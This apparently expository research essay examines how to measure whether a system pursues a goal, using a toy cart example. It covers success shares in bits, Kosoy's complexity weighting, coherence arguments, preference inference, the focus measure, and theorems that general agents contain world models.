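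So g equals the evidence in bits only if all we learn is that the system reached a certain level, and a system with the goal would be sure to reach it. An observer who knows the exact score should use it, and one who knows the individual turns can get still more evidence from them, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they measure goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's actions.

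### The best of N tries

Armstrong's question about random tries suggests another way to interpret the numbers. Suppose a process produced N results at random and kept the best. We see only that result and want to estimate N.

Imagine that we time the carts, so that ties are negligible, and describe each time by its percentile x, the fraction of random carts that are slower. A single random cart is equally likely to land at any percentile. The probability that all N land at x or below is xᴺ, and differentiating this gives the likelihood of N when the best of them is exactly at x:

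likelihood of N = N·xᴺ⁻¹.

The likelihood is highest at N = −1/ln x. For a cart on the edge of the fastest sixteenth, x is 15/16 and the best estimate of N is about 15.5 tries. For one on the edge of the fastest 1,024th, the estimate is about 1,023.5. The estimate is therefore close to 1 / success share, so a score of g bits corresponds to the best of roughly 2ᵍ tries.

The estimate is rough, however. For a result at the edge of the fastest sixteenth, the best-fitting N is 15.5, but every N from 4 to 41 has at least half the likelihood of that value. Even the best-fitting N makes the result only about six times as probable as a single random try would. The ratio is below sixteen because the best of 15 or 16 random carts often misses the fastest sixteenth.

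The method also fails when a goal can only be met or missed. The probability that at least one of N random carts meets goal B is 1 − (15/16)ᴺ, which rises towards 1 as N grows, so success at B gives no upper limit on N.

We also can't tell from a large N who or what did the selecting. The cart might have compared many routes on a map before setting off, or an engineer might have built many carts and kept the fastest.

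### Testing neurons against chance

Biologists face this question when they suspect that evolution has optimised part of an organism for a particular function. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, presents a test that he developed with Wiktor Młynarski, Thomas Sokolowski and Gašper Tkačik. They test whether a system's utility is higher than expected by chance, rather than whether it is the highest possible, because evolution may not have reached the optimum.

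The researchers' null hypothesis is that a system's parameters come from a uniform distribution over all the physically possible settings. Under the alternative, a setting θ has probability proportional to exp(βU(θ)), where U is the proposed utility and β is a positive number. At β = 0 the distribution would be uniform, and as β grows it concentrates on the settings with the highest utility. The researchers find the β that makes the data most probable, compare that probability with the one at β = 0, and run simulations to see how large the ratio would get by chance. If the measurements are precise, they can take a shortcut and calculate the success share, which here is the share of random settings that have at least as much utility as the real one.

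They used the shortcut on 250 neurons from the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Each neuron has a receptive field, the pattern of light it responds to. An influential theory holds that these patterns make responses sparse, meaning that each neuron barely responds to most natural images and responds strongly to a few. They calculated the sparseness of each receptive field and of a million random ones. They counted a neuron as optimised if its field scored higher for sparseness than 95% of the random ones, which corresponds to about 4.3 bits.

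Of the 250 neurons, 204 passed, whereas about 12 or 13 would have passed by chance. The average utility of the real receptive fields was higher than that of 99.6% of the random ones, which corresponds to about 8 bits.

Hledík also reports how good the receptive fields are, which Armstrong found the bits leave out. On a scale where random fields average 0 and the best possible field gets 1, the neurons as a population scored 0.69. They seemed to fall into three groups, with 135 neurons at 0.94, 95 at 0.52 and 20 near zero. Reporting this score guards against the common mistake of treating any detectable improvement over chance as important, since with enough data a test can detect one that is too small to matter to the animal.

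The result is good evidence that these receptive fields are not uniformly random, but uniform randomness is a weak alternative hypothesis. Most random patterns of light and dark look like static on a screen. If neurons grew smooth, compact receptive fields for some unrelated reason, those fields might also do better than most random patterns. The test can't rule that out unless such fields are common in the reference distribution. Even if evolution or learning did favour sparse responses, a neuron with a fixed receptive field is more like the cart with jammed steering than the one that looks for its charger.

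The uniform distribution also isn't fully neutral, because the result depends on how researchers write down their parameters. Suppose a parameter can lie anywhere from 1 to 100, and any value above 10 works well. If we spread the probability evenly over the parameter, about 91% of settings succeed and success counts as 0.14 bits. If we spread it evenly over the parameter's logarithm, half succeed and success counts as one bit. Hledík discusses this dependence and offers a more general version of the method in which researchers state the reference distribution separately.

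Comparing different goals can be more informative than comparing one goal with chance, because it can show whether success is specific to one goal. The group studied 117 cells in the rat retina and tested two theories of what they do. The cells score 0.85 out of 1 at signaling how the light differs from what its recent past predicts, but they do worse than random settings would at tracking the light level from moment to moment.

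In the worm *C. elegans*, the researchers asked whether neurons are positioned to keep their connections to muscles and sense organs short. The scores were above 0.9, but the theory didn't specify how fast the penalty for a connection grows with its length, so the researchers estimated that from the same neurons. The penalty grew as length to the power of roughly 1.6 for connections to muscles, 1.9 for connections to sense organs and about 0.5 for connections between neurons. The scores may therefore be high partly because the goal was fitted to the worm. Kosoy's approach limits this kind of freedom by penalising complicated utility functions.

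## Goals chosen to fit the behaviour

An observer who waits until the cart has finished its run can always name a goal that the cart met. If it went left, right, right, left, left, left, right, left, right, right, the goal could be to take exactly that route. Only one route in 1,024 meets this goal, so the success share is as small as for goal C. It would be careless to multiply the odds by 1,024, because the same reasoning would apply to any route, including one the cart chose by tossing coins.

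### A utility function for every policy

The trick works for whole policies too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the recipe. Take any policy, and define a utility function that pays 1 at each step if the system does what the policy specifies for its history so far, and 0 otherwise. The system's own policy then collects the maximum at every step. (If the length of a run depends on the system's actions, one wrong action might buy a longer run and so more points. Paying nothing after the first wrong action removes that incentive.)

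In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ran into the same ambiguity in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Even if we know a system's whole policy and assume it is optimal, many reward functions fit it. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is optimal for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that some of this ambiguity, such as the choice of zero point and unit, is harmless. Ng and Russell dealt with the rest by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rules out the zero reward but not Shah's recipe, which can make the observed policy beat every other by a wide margin.

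Shah was replying to an argument that intelligent systems would have goals, which starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of a creature that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It would pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it would have its original fruit and less money. According to theorems about such cases, a system that avoids every loss of this kind must act as if it maximises expected utility. Some people concluded that a very intelligent system would pursue goals.

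Shah's counterexample is a robot that just twitches. It maximises the utility function that the recipe builds from its twitches, so it satisfies the theorems, and there is no obvious way to exploit it. But it isn't goal-directed in any ordinary sense. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard its power supply, whereas this one will twitch until it breaks. The utility function that fits its behaviour will then assign the highest utility to its breaking at that exact moment. Every system maximises some utility function in this way, so the fact that a system does so is not evidence that it has goals.

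Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. She argues that the theorems could matter without ruling out any behaviour, because they could still make some behaviour more probable. She also argues that a system can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

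Suppose a shopping assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount that limits you to evenings. You now pay $6 for no more than you had at $5. We could explain this by inventing a preference for exactly that series of purchases. But if the assistant actually prefers you to have more money, it has a reason to change how it shops.

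Grace expects a system that becomes more coherent to keep much the same goals and pursue them more consistently. A creature that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting the precise sequence of trades it made. So she thinks that pressure towards coherence usually makes systems more goal-directed, and rarely produces a twitching robot. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years under this pressure. AI Impacts adds that a system would have to notice the conflict between its preferences, stand to lose enough by it to care, and be able to change those preferences.

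In a comment, Shah largely agreed, provided that the system already cares about something and that what it cares about is probably simple. He denied only that intelligence alone guarantees that a system cares about anything. His second condition, simplicity, matters here because an observer who thinks simple goals are more probable than complicated ones has a reason to doubt goals chosen to fit the behaviour.

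### The price of a fitted goal

To see the error in the careless observer's calculation, suppose the hypothesis is that the cart pursues one of the 1,024 exact routes, each equally likely to be its goal. Such a cart always takes its goal route, so the probability that it takes any particular route is the probability that the route is its goal, which is 1/1,024. A cart that turns at random takes that route with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever route the cart takes.

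The cart's success gives the observer ten bits of evidence that it has a goal, but choosing which goal to credit it with takes ten bits, which cancels that evidence. Choosing from a shorter list takes fewer bits. Suppose the observer allows only four goals: always right, always left, and alternating turns that start with either. If the cart takes one of these routes, the chance of that particular route was 1/4 for a cart with a goal from the list and 1/1,024 for a random cart. The ratio is 256, which raises the observer's probability that the cart has a goal from 1% to 72%.

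Treating all the goals on a list as equally likely is crude, and it isn't obvious who should write the list. We can avoid both problems by giving goals with longer descriptions lower prior probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function, K(U), is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it in some fixed language. If we wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of K bits would turn up with probability 2^(−K). We can therefore use 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of the goal, up to a constant, so that each extra bit in its shortest description halves the prior.

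The table below shows the effect for the cart, using an invented language and taking uniformly random turns as the reference. The first three rows are for the cart that always turned right, and the last is for a cart that took the irregular route D.

| Goal | Bits to state it (assumed) | Bits from success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right at the first junction) | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B (right at the first four) | 5 | 4 | −1 |
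| C (right every time) | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| D (the irregular route) | 12 | 10 | −2 |

Success at D was strong evidence when the observer named D in advance and gave it a prior of 1%. An observer would need a special reason to give one particular route so high a prior. An observer who has no such reason, and thinks of D only after seeing the cart take that route, has to count the twelve bits against D.

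The description lengths depend on the language. Switching languages adds at most a constant to any length, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so a difference of a few bits means little. There is no general method for computing K(U). Any program we find that specifies the goal gives only an upper limit, so if we miss the shortest one, we overestimate K(U).

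### Kosoy's weighting

Kosoy combines the description length with her measure g, the success share in bits. In the notation used to define g, the probability that the system has utility function U is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)].

A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if few policies do as well at it. The base-two logarithm of the right-hand side is g − K(U), shown in the last column of the table. Kosoy uses it as a score for how much of an agent the system is. Goals A, B and C all fit the cart that always turned right, but C gets more than 99% of their combined weight.

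The formula looks like Bayes' rule with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior, but it isn't obvious why dividing by the success share should give a likelihood. The following derivation is a reconstruction, and Kosoy may have had other reasons for the formula. Suppose that a system with goal U sets itself a standard and then picks at random, according to ξ, among the policies that meet it. Suppose also that its standard was exactly the level it reached. Then

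P(π* | U) = ξ(π*) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)].

The numerator is the probability of π* in the reference distribution. Dividing by the success share increases this probability, because the system has ruled out all the policies that fall short. The numerator is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we compare goals. Multiplying what remains by the prior gives Kosoy's formula.

It also cancels when we compare a goal with no goal, since a system without a goal follows π* with probability ξ(π*). If we thought beforehand that systems with and without goals were equally common, and that each goal U had probability 2^(−K(U)), then g − K(U) would be the logarithm of the odds that the system has goal U rather than none. A score of zero would mean even odds, and goal C's score of 7 would mean odds of 128 to 1 in its favour.

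The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used the same reasoning to explain how people learn a concept from a few examples. If someone told you that 16, 8, 2 and 64 were examples of a kind of number between 1 and 100, you would probably guess powers of two, though even numbers fit as well. The range contains 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 upwards. Assuming the person picked the examples at random from the right set, each one is 50/6 times more probable if that set is the powers of two than if it is the even numbers, and all four together are about 4,800 times more probable. Under what Tenenbaum called the size principle, we should prefer the smallest hypothesis that fits, and prefer it more strongly with each example. For the cart, A allows 512 routes and C only one. A cart whose goal concerned only its first turn would have had no reason to turn right at the other nine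 junctions.

The derivation assumes, generously, that the system was aiming for exactly the level it reached. No other standard would make its policy more probable, so the observer has again chosen something to fit the behaviour. Suppose the cart's utility is the number of right turns it makes before its first left. It could have aimed for anything from zero to ten, and if we treat these eleven standards as equally likely, the all-right route is only 186 times as probable as under random turning, instead of 1,024 times. This reduces the evidence by about 2.5 bits, which is small compared with the reduction for choosing the goal to fit the behaviour. More seriously, the assumption allows the observer to explain a poor performance, such as the seven right turns that counted against the goal earlier, as the result of low ambition.

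### Goals that copy the policy

Penalising long descriptions counts against the goal "take exactly this route" because a route usually has a long description. But the description may be short if a short program produced the route. One reader of a summary of Kosoy's proposal raised this problem. Suppose ξ gives every sequence of actions the same probability, and a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain. The formula would then seem to assign the person a utility function that is 1 if they act exactly as a copy of their brain would and 0 otherwise.

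The objection is right about uniform ξ. Suppose a 50-bit program completely describes an automaton that makes 10,000 choices between two options. Only one of the 2^10,000 possible sequences of choices matches the automaton's, so g is 10,000 bits for the goal "act like this automaton". Stating that goal takes about 50 bits, because it only has to include the program. The automaton therefore scores about 9,950, however pointless its behaviour is.

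A sensible goal scores lower than the copy. Suppose the automaton controls a heater, that "keep the room warm" takes 30 bits to state, and that one sequence of choices in 2^9,000 keeps the room as warm. This goal scores 8,970, almost a thousand bits less than the copy. The longer the automaton runs, the more choices it makes that hardly affect the temperature, and each of them adds to the copy's score.

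Using Kosoy's simplicity prior for ξ fixes this by penalizing policies for their description length as well. Then g is at most the description length of the system's own policy plus a constant, or about 50 bits for the automaton. The copy goal still takes about 50 bits to describe, so the score falls from 9,950 to roughly zero.

A high score therefore requires a goal that is much simpler to state than the policy. The twitching robot has no such goal, because the description of its utility function contains its whole policy.

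Any other policy that does as well also limits g. A program that plays chess by searching every possible line to the end is short, although it would take far too long to run. No chess program does better against a perfect opponent, so g for winning such games can't exceed the length of the exhaustive program, which consists mainly of the rules of chess and a search routine. The goal also has to include the rules, so after we subtract the goal's length, the score for even the best chess program is at most about the length of the search routine. For skilled play to score higher, ξ has to exclude or penalise programs that take too long. Kosoy's fuller definition does include parameters for computational resources.

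In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests a related test, on which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. We could also write one that models the whole world and works out which action best satisfies a preference for those exact twitches, but it would be longer and no more accurate. We would also have to know the twitches before we could write down the goal, so the goal can't help us predict them.

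Fernandez has a second version of the test for observers with limited time. We could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. Shah objected that, for many people without technical knowledge, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, yet they needn't worry about their laptops taking over the world. This objection counts against the second version because that version's answer depends on what the observer knows. A short program that predicts the laptop mechanically may exist even if the laptop's owner couldn't write it.

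### Telling goals from irrationality

So far we have assumed that a system with a goal is reasonably good at achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They split a person's policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

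The cart that always turns right may want right turns and choose whatever it wants most. It may want nothing and just follow its route. Or it may hate right turns and always choose the action it likes least. All three accounts predict the same behaviour at every junction, so watching the cart for longer or moving it to another building won't show which one is correct.

The paper shows that preferring the simplest account isn't enough to identify what the person wants. In any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the accounts in which the person wants nothing, or wants only to follow their own policy, are almost as short as the shortest possible account. A short extra instruction also turns any account into a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what the person wants. If that instruction took two bits, the reversed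 version would still be a quarter as probable as the original. Someone who relied on the reversed version to help the person would do them as much harm as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is considerably more complicated than the shortest one. It has to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding. These reasons support the conjecture but don't prove it.

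Kosoy's weighting handles the strange accounts fairly well. If we say the cart wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so g is zero. If we say it wants only to follow its own policy, g is about equal to the goal's description length, provided that ξ favours simple policies, and the two cancel. If we say it hates right turns, no policy does worse than the one it follows, so g is zero and the description length makes the score negative. The goal "turn right every time" doesn't score much above zero either, because the habit is as simple as the goal. But a cart that found its way to the charger through a large, irregular building could score well above all of these.

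The weighting does this by assuming that systems tend to do well at what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann left open. They call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them, and they think any successful method will need some. This one works badly for people who fail in systematic ways. If someone means to exercise every evening but watches television instead, their success at watching television counts as evidence that they want to watch it. As the paper points out, failing at something achievable doesn't show that you wanted to fail. Occasional random lapses wouldn't mislead the observer for long, but the same lapse every evening would.

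A critic of the paper replied that its argument would also undermine physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and they could split it in strange ways. For example, the universe might have started as a void, with a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Yet most of us think physicists can use simplicity to find the right laws. Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to predicting what a person will do, and he agrees that simplicity helps with that. Dividing the person's behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further step, and we can't use better predictions to check whether we have done it correctly.

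The critic also attacked the conjecture, arguing that if people's behaviour really does come from wants and a planner, the shortest program for producing it might contain both. The strange accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program. Showing that the reasonable account is complicated doesn't show that a shorter one exists. Armstrong replied that the reasonable account also determines how far each choice falls short of the best one, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behaviour alone. The critic seems right that the paper leaves this open. But even if the reasonable account turned out to be the shortest, its reversed twin would be only a few bits longer. That would be harmless in physics, where the twin would predict the same events, but it matters here because the observer wants to take the reward function out of the account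 and use it alone.

Another commenter suggested using more evidence, such as people saying that they would be exercising now if they were more rational. Armstrong replied that speech is also behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption about when people mean what they say. Someone who says they regret watching television instead of exercising may wish they had exercised, or may only want to seem as if they do.

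## What changes when the goal is harder to satisfy

An observer who finds a success unconvincing can require a harder one. For example, if four right turns in a row might be luck, the observer can require ten. But a goal can be harder in several ways, and some of them don't make success stronger evidence that the system pursues the goal.

### Four ways to make a goal harder

We can tighten a goal so that fewer policies meet it. Going from goal B (right at the first four junctions) to goal C (right every time) cuts the successful routes from 64 to one. This usually makes success stronger evidence, but not if the goal becomes too hard even for systems that pursue it.

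We can also give the reward in fewer places. A trainer might give a point for each right turn and treat ten points as success, or give a single point at the end to a cart that turned right ten times. Rewarding only at the end gives a learning procedure less feedback, so fewer carts may learn the task. But the same single route succeeds under both rules, so the success share stays at 1/1,024. If pursuers are equally competent under both rules, success is equally strong evidence that a cart pursues the goal.

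A goal can be harder to satisfy because it requires success in more situations, such as several buildings instead of one. Success is then much stronger evidence that the system pursues the goal if each building calls for different behaviour, but only slightly stronger if one habit works in all of them.

Finally, a goal can take longer to describe. "Turn right every time unless the ceiling is purple" is longer than goal C, but in a building with white ceilings the same route satisfies both. The extra words lower the goal's prior probability without making success stronger evidence for it. Success at goal D, the irregular route, was stronger evidence because no common habit produces that route, not because D takes longer to describe than C.

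### When a tighter standard helps

If systems that pursue a goal sometimes fail at it, the likelihood ratio for success is

competence / success share.

Making the goal harder to satisfy normally lowers both competence and the success share. Success becomes stronger evidence that the system pursues the goal only if competence falls by a smaller factor than the success share.

To compare B and C, suppose the cart's goal is to make as many right turns as it can before its first left. The cart meets B with four or more right turns, and C with ten.

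| Standard | Competence | Success share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 1/16 | 14.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 1/1,024 | 20.5 |
| C | 0.001 | 1/1,024 | 1.02 |

Between B and C, the success share falls by a factor of 64. If competence falls from 0.9 to 0.02, a factor of 45, success at C is slightly stronger evidence than success at B. If competence falls to 0.001, a factor of 900, success at C is almost no evidence. Success at B and success at C are equally strong evidence when competence at C is 0.9/64, or about 1.4%.

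Every cart that meets C has already met B, so the only new information comes from the last six junctions. A random cart turns right at all six with probability 1/64. In the second row of the table, a pursuer that has met B does so with probability 0.02/0.9, or about 53% per junction, barely better than the random cart's 50%. In the last row, the figure is only 32% per junction, which is worse than random. That could happen if planning each turn drained the battery, so that carts with a goal tended to stall near the end while random carts kept rolling.

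Making the goal harder to satisfy strengthens the evidence considerably if competence per junction stays well above chance. For a cart whose steering works nine times in ten, each extra junction multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The ratio is 10.5 for success at B and reaches 357 by the tenth junction.

### What failure tells us

The likelihood ratio for failure is

(1 − competence) / (1 − success share).

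With a competence of 0.9, a cart that pursues the goal fails at B one time in ten, while a random cart fails 15 times in 16. The ratio of these failure rates is about 0.11, so an observer who was 50% confident that the cart pursues the goal would drop to about 10% after seeing it fail. With a competence of 0.02 at C, the ratio is 0.98, and the same observer would drop only to 49.5%. Failing a very hard test is weak evidence that a cart doesn't pursue the goal, because carts that do pursue it fail almost as often as random ones.

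This matters when we choose a test. Suppose the observer is 50% confident that a cart pursues the goal, the cart does pursue it, and the observer can run only one test. If they test for B, nine times in ten the cart will succeed and their confidence will rise to 94%. If they test for C, their confidence will rise to 95% one time in fifty and stay at roughly 50% the rest of the time. So B is a much better test, even though success at C is stronger evidence.

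Very easy tests are useful mainly for ruling goals out. Almost any cart that pursued goal A would manage one right turn at the first junction. Turning right there only doubles the odds that the cart pursues A, but turning left would nearly eliminate the possibility.

### Pursuing a goal badly

In *Focus*, the forum writer adamShimi (2020) objects to any measure of goal-directedness based on success. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, and we can predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. It would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped trying to win.

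AlphaGo's defeat by AlphaZero barely changes the odds that winning is AlphaGo's goal, because even a player trying to win would lose to AlphaZero. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Repeated losses to beginners would be stronger evidence against that goal. adamShimi accepts that having a goal may require a minimum level of competence, since someone who plays badly enough may not be trying to win.

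The essay proposes measuring *focus* instead of success. We take a goal, defined as a set of states, and write a reward function that gives 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. We then collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including policies from training runs that stopped early. The closer a system's policy is to this collection, the greater its focus on the goal. We could measure the distance by counting the situations in which two policies choose different actions. A half-trained Go player would have full focus on winning, no matter how often it lost, because its policy is in the collection.

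It is hard to decide how much training to require. With no minimum, every policy belongs to the collection, because training could start from that policy and stop at once. adamShimi suggested that training should update every state at least once. But a player who had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, as Joe Collman pointed out in the comments, so bad players would drop out of the collection again. Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every state would already have learned that the fruit is bitter, so by this measure the person counts as less focused on sweetness because they didn't know that. adamShimi conceded that the condition didn't work and had no replacement.

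Anyone estimating how likely a system with the goal is to succeed has to say how able and well informed such systems usually are. A beginner and a master may both be trying to win a game, but they succeed at very different rates. If we count hopeless players as typical of those trying to win, the expected success rate is close to chance, and neither a win nor a loss is much evidence about whether a player is trying to win.

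A commenter called xuan described one way to be more specific, using a method that xuan and colleagues developed. The observer assumes that an agent does a limited search for a plan, carries out part of the plan, and then searches again. An agent can fail because it searches badly or because it doesn't search for long. The method models these two causes separately, and the observer can use it to infer a goal even from an attempt that fails or doubles back. However, the observer has to see the agent's actions as well as the result.

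### The ceiling set by habits

When 5% of the carts without the goal always turned right, adding junctions never raised the likelihood ratio above 20. Any test has a similar limit if some systems without the goal succeed by habit and keep succeeding as we tighten the standard. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of systems without the goal that do this, which for these carts is 1/0.05 = 20.

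If pursuers sometimes fail, making the goal harder to satisfy eventually makes success weaker evidence of pursuit. Suppose again that a pursuer's steering works nine times in ten, that 5% of the other carts always turn right, and that the rest turn at random. The table shows what we can infer about a cart that turns right at every junction.

| Junctions | Pursuers that succeed | Other carts that succeed | Likelihood ratio |
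|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 10.9% | 6.0 |
| 7 | 48% | 5.7% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 35% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| 20 | 12% | 5.0% | 2.4 |
| 30 | 4% | 5.0% | 0.85 |

Up to seven junctions, each extra turn removes a larger share of the lucky carts than of the pursuers. After that, few lucky carts remain, while pursuers keep making mistakes. At thirty junctions, a perfect run is slight evidence against the cart having the goal, because a jammed steering wheel turns right more reliably than a cart that is trying to turn right.

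A harder test can raise the ratio above this ceiling only if the carts that always turn right fail it. These carts do not meet goal D, so if the observer names D in advance, the ratio for meeting it is about 376. The ratio for C is only 6.8, although both goals allow only one route and the fallible carts are equally likely to complete either.

### Goals that are too easy

Focus also works poorly at the other extreme, for goals that hardly any policy could miss. If the goal includes every state, for example, every system has full focus on it. adamShimi therefore wanted to discount a goal according to how trivial it is, and first suggested measuring this by the number of states the goal includes. That number can be misleading, as with the lobby, which was only one room out of 100 even though half the routes led to it.

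A later version of focus measures a goal's triviality by how soon a policy that picks every action at random reaches it. Triviality is 1 divided by the number of steps until that policy's probability of being in a goal state reaches some threshold. The measure takes the proportion of starting points from which the system reaches the goal, excluding those from which no system could, and subtracts the triviality. It then averages the result over many environments and treats a negative average as zero.

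Suppose a cart always reaches its destination. If a cart moving at random would take two steps to pass the threshold, the triviality is 1/2 and the score is 0.5. If it would take fifty, the triviality is 1/50 and the score is 0.98. If triviality were based on the probability that a random cart *ever* arrives, rather than on how long it takes, it would be 1 for every destination in a small building with no dead ends, because a cart that wanders for long enough will visit every room.

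The success share deals with the same problem by setting a deadline, and it is more sensitive to rare successes. Subtracting the triviality removes goals that anything would achieve, but it hardly distinguishes between goals that are difficult to reach by chance. If a random cart takes about 100 steps to find one room and about 10,000 to find another, a cart that always reaches its destination scores 0.99 for the first room and 0.9999 for the second. With a deadline of ten steps, however, a random cart is roughly a hundred times less likely to reach the second room in time, so reaching it can be about a hundred times stronger evidence.

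### Success at many tasks

Requiring success in several situations is most useful when the situations are independent, meaning that a system without the goal is no more likely to succeed in one because it has succeeded in another. Its probabilities of success then multiply. For example, the goal might be to reach the lobby in each of three buildings, where each building has four junctions and only one of its 16 routes leads to the lobby. If the layouts are unrelated, a cart that turns at random reaches all three lobbies with probability 1/16³, or 1 in 4,096. A cart that pursues the lobby and finds it nine times in ten reaches all three with probability 0.73, which gives a likelihood ratio of almost 3,000.

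Suppose the lobby in every building is at the end of the route that takes only right turns, and 5% of the carts without the goal always turn right. The ratio is about 8 after one building and only 14.5 after all three. A cart that passes the first test may well have passed because it always turns right, and such a cart would pass the other tests too. Many successes can therefore be weak evidence if the tasks are similar.

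Testing a system in varied environments also helps to show which goal it has. Collman pointed out that, by the original definition of focus, a system trying to fetch bananas is also fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". He suggested testing it in many environments and using its lowest focus in any of them. These would include a room with no bananas and a chess position it could win in one move. If it ignores the chessboard, winning at chess probably wasn't part of its goal.

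adamShimi liked the idea but replied that a system's focus on a larger goal is always at least as great as its focus on any smaller goal contained in it. That seems wrong in the room without bananas. No policy can fetch any there, so every policy is as good as any other for the banana goal. The combined goal still rewards winning the game, and training on it would produce policies that make the winning move. The banana fetcher is further from those policies, so its focus on the larger goal is lower.

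### What general success requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a system that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. The cart's trip through ten junctions wouldn't qualify, because the cart can't go back. The theorem also assumes that the agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number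 of steps in the longest sequence.

The main assumption is that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, meaning that its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal one. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or plans its actions.

If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate that we can extract from the agent's policy, then

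|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose that a command to turn right works with probability 0.9. If the agent has a δ of 0.1 for goals up to depth 51, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.063 of the true value. The same bound holds for an agent with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, if it maintains that δ for goals up to depth 451. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it does well enough, relative to an optimal agent, at very long tasks.

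The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a cart can return to a junction as often as it likes. We ask it either to flash its lights and then have *at most* r of its next 50 right-turn commands work, or to sound its horn and then have *more than* r of them work. It can't influence how many commands work, so it should choose the likelier option. If r is 10, it should sound its horn. As we raise r, an optimal cart switches to flashing its lights when r reaches 45, so we can infer that commands work about 90% of the time. A less competent cart may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. We can recover the whole model from the cart's choices alone by repeating this for other actions and states.

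Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises disorder in its environment acts deterministically. The theorem is often taken to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But the supposed model may be a policy that takes the same action in every state, so even a cart with jammed steering could count as having one. Their own theorem rules this out, because a cart that always did the same thing would lose many of the bets.

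Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal decided by the very next step, even though we can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from its policy. An agent's policy must contain the model only if the agent can handle sequences of steps, however wide its range of immediate goals.

Their experiments suggest that the competence assumption can be relaxed and that good average performance may be enough, although the environment was very small. The researchers trained agents on records of random movement in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

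*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't see the whole state. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets will succeed at least half as often as one that always picks the better bet, so a δ of 1/2 or more would let it pass even if it knew nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't act randomly. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a related result for agents that see only part of their environment, if we can reset and test them repeatedly.

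### Why a world model is not yet a goal

A world model makes some explanations of a system's success, such as a single fixed habit, less plausible. But we can't learn from it what the system is trying to achieve. The theorem derives the model from the agent's policy and goals, so we have to supply the goals and can't use the theorem to discover them. Inferring a goal from the model and policy is the task of inverse reinforcement learning.

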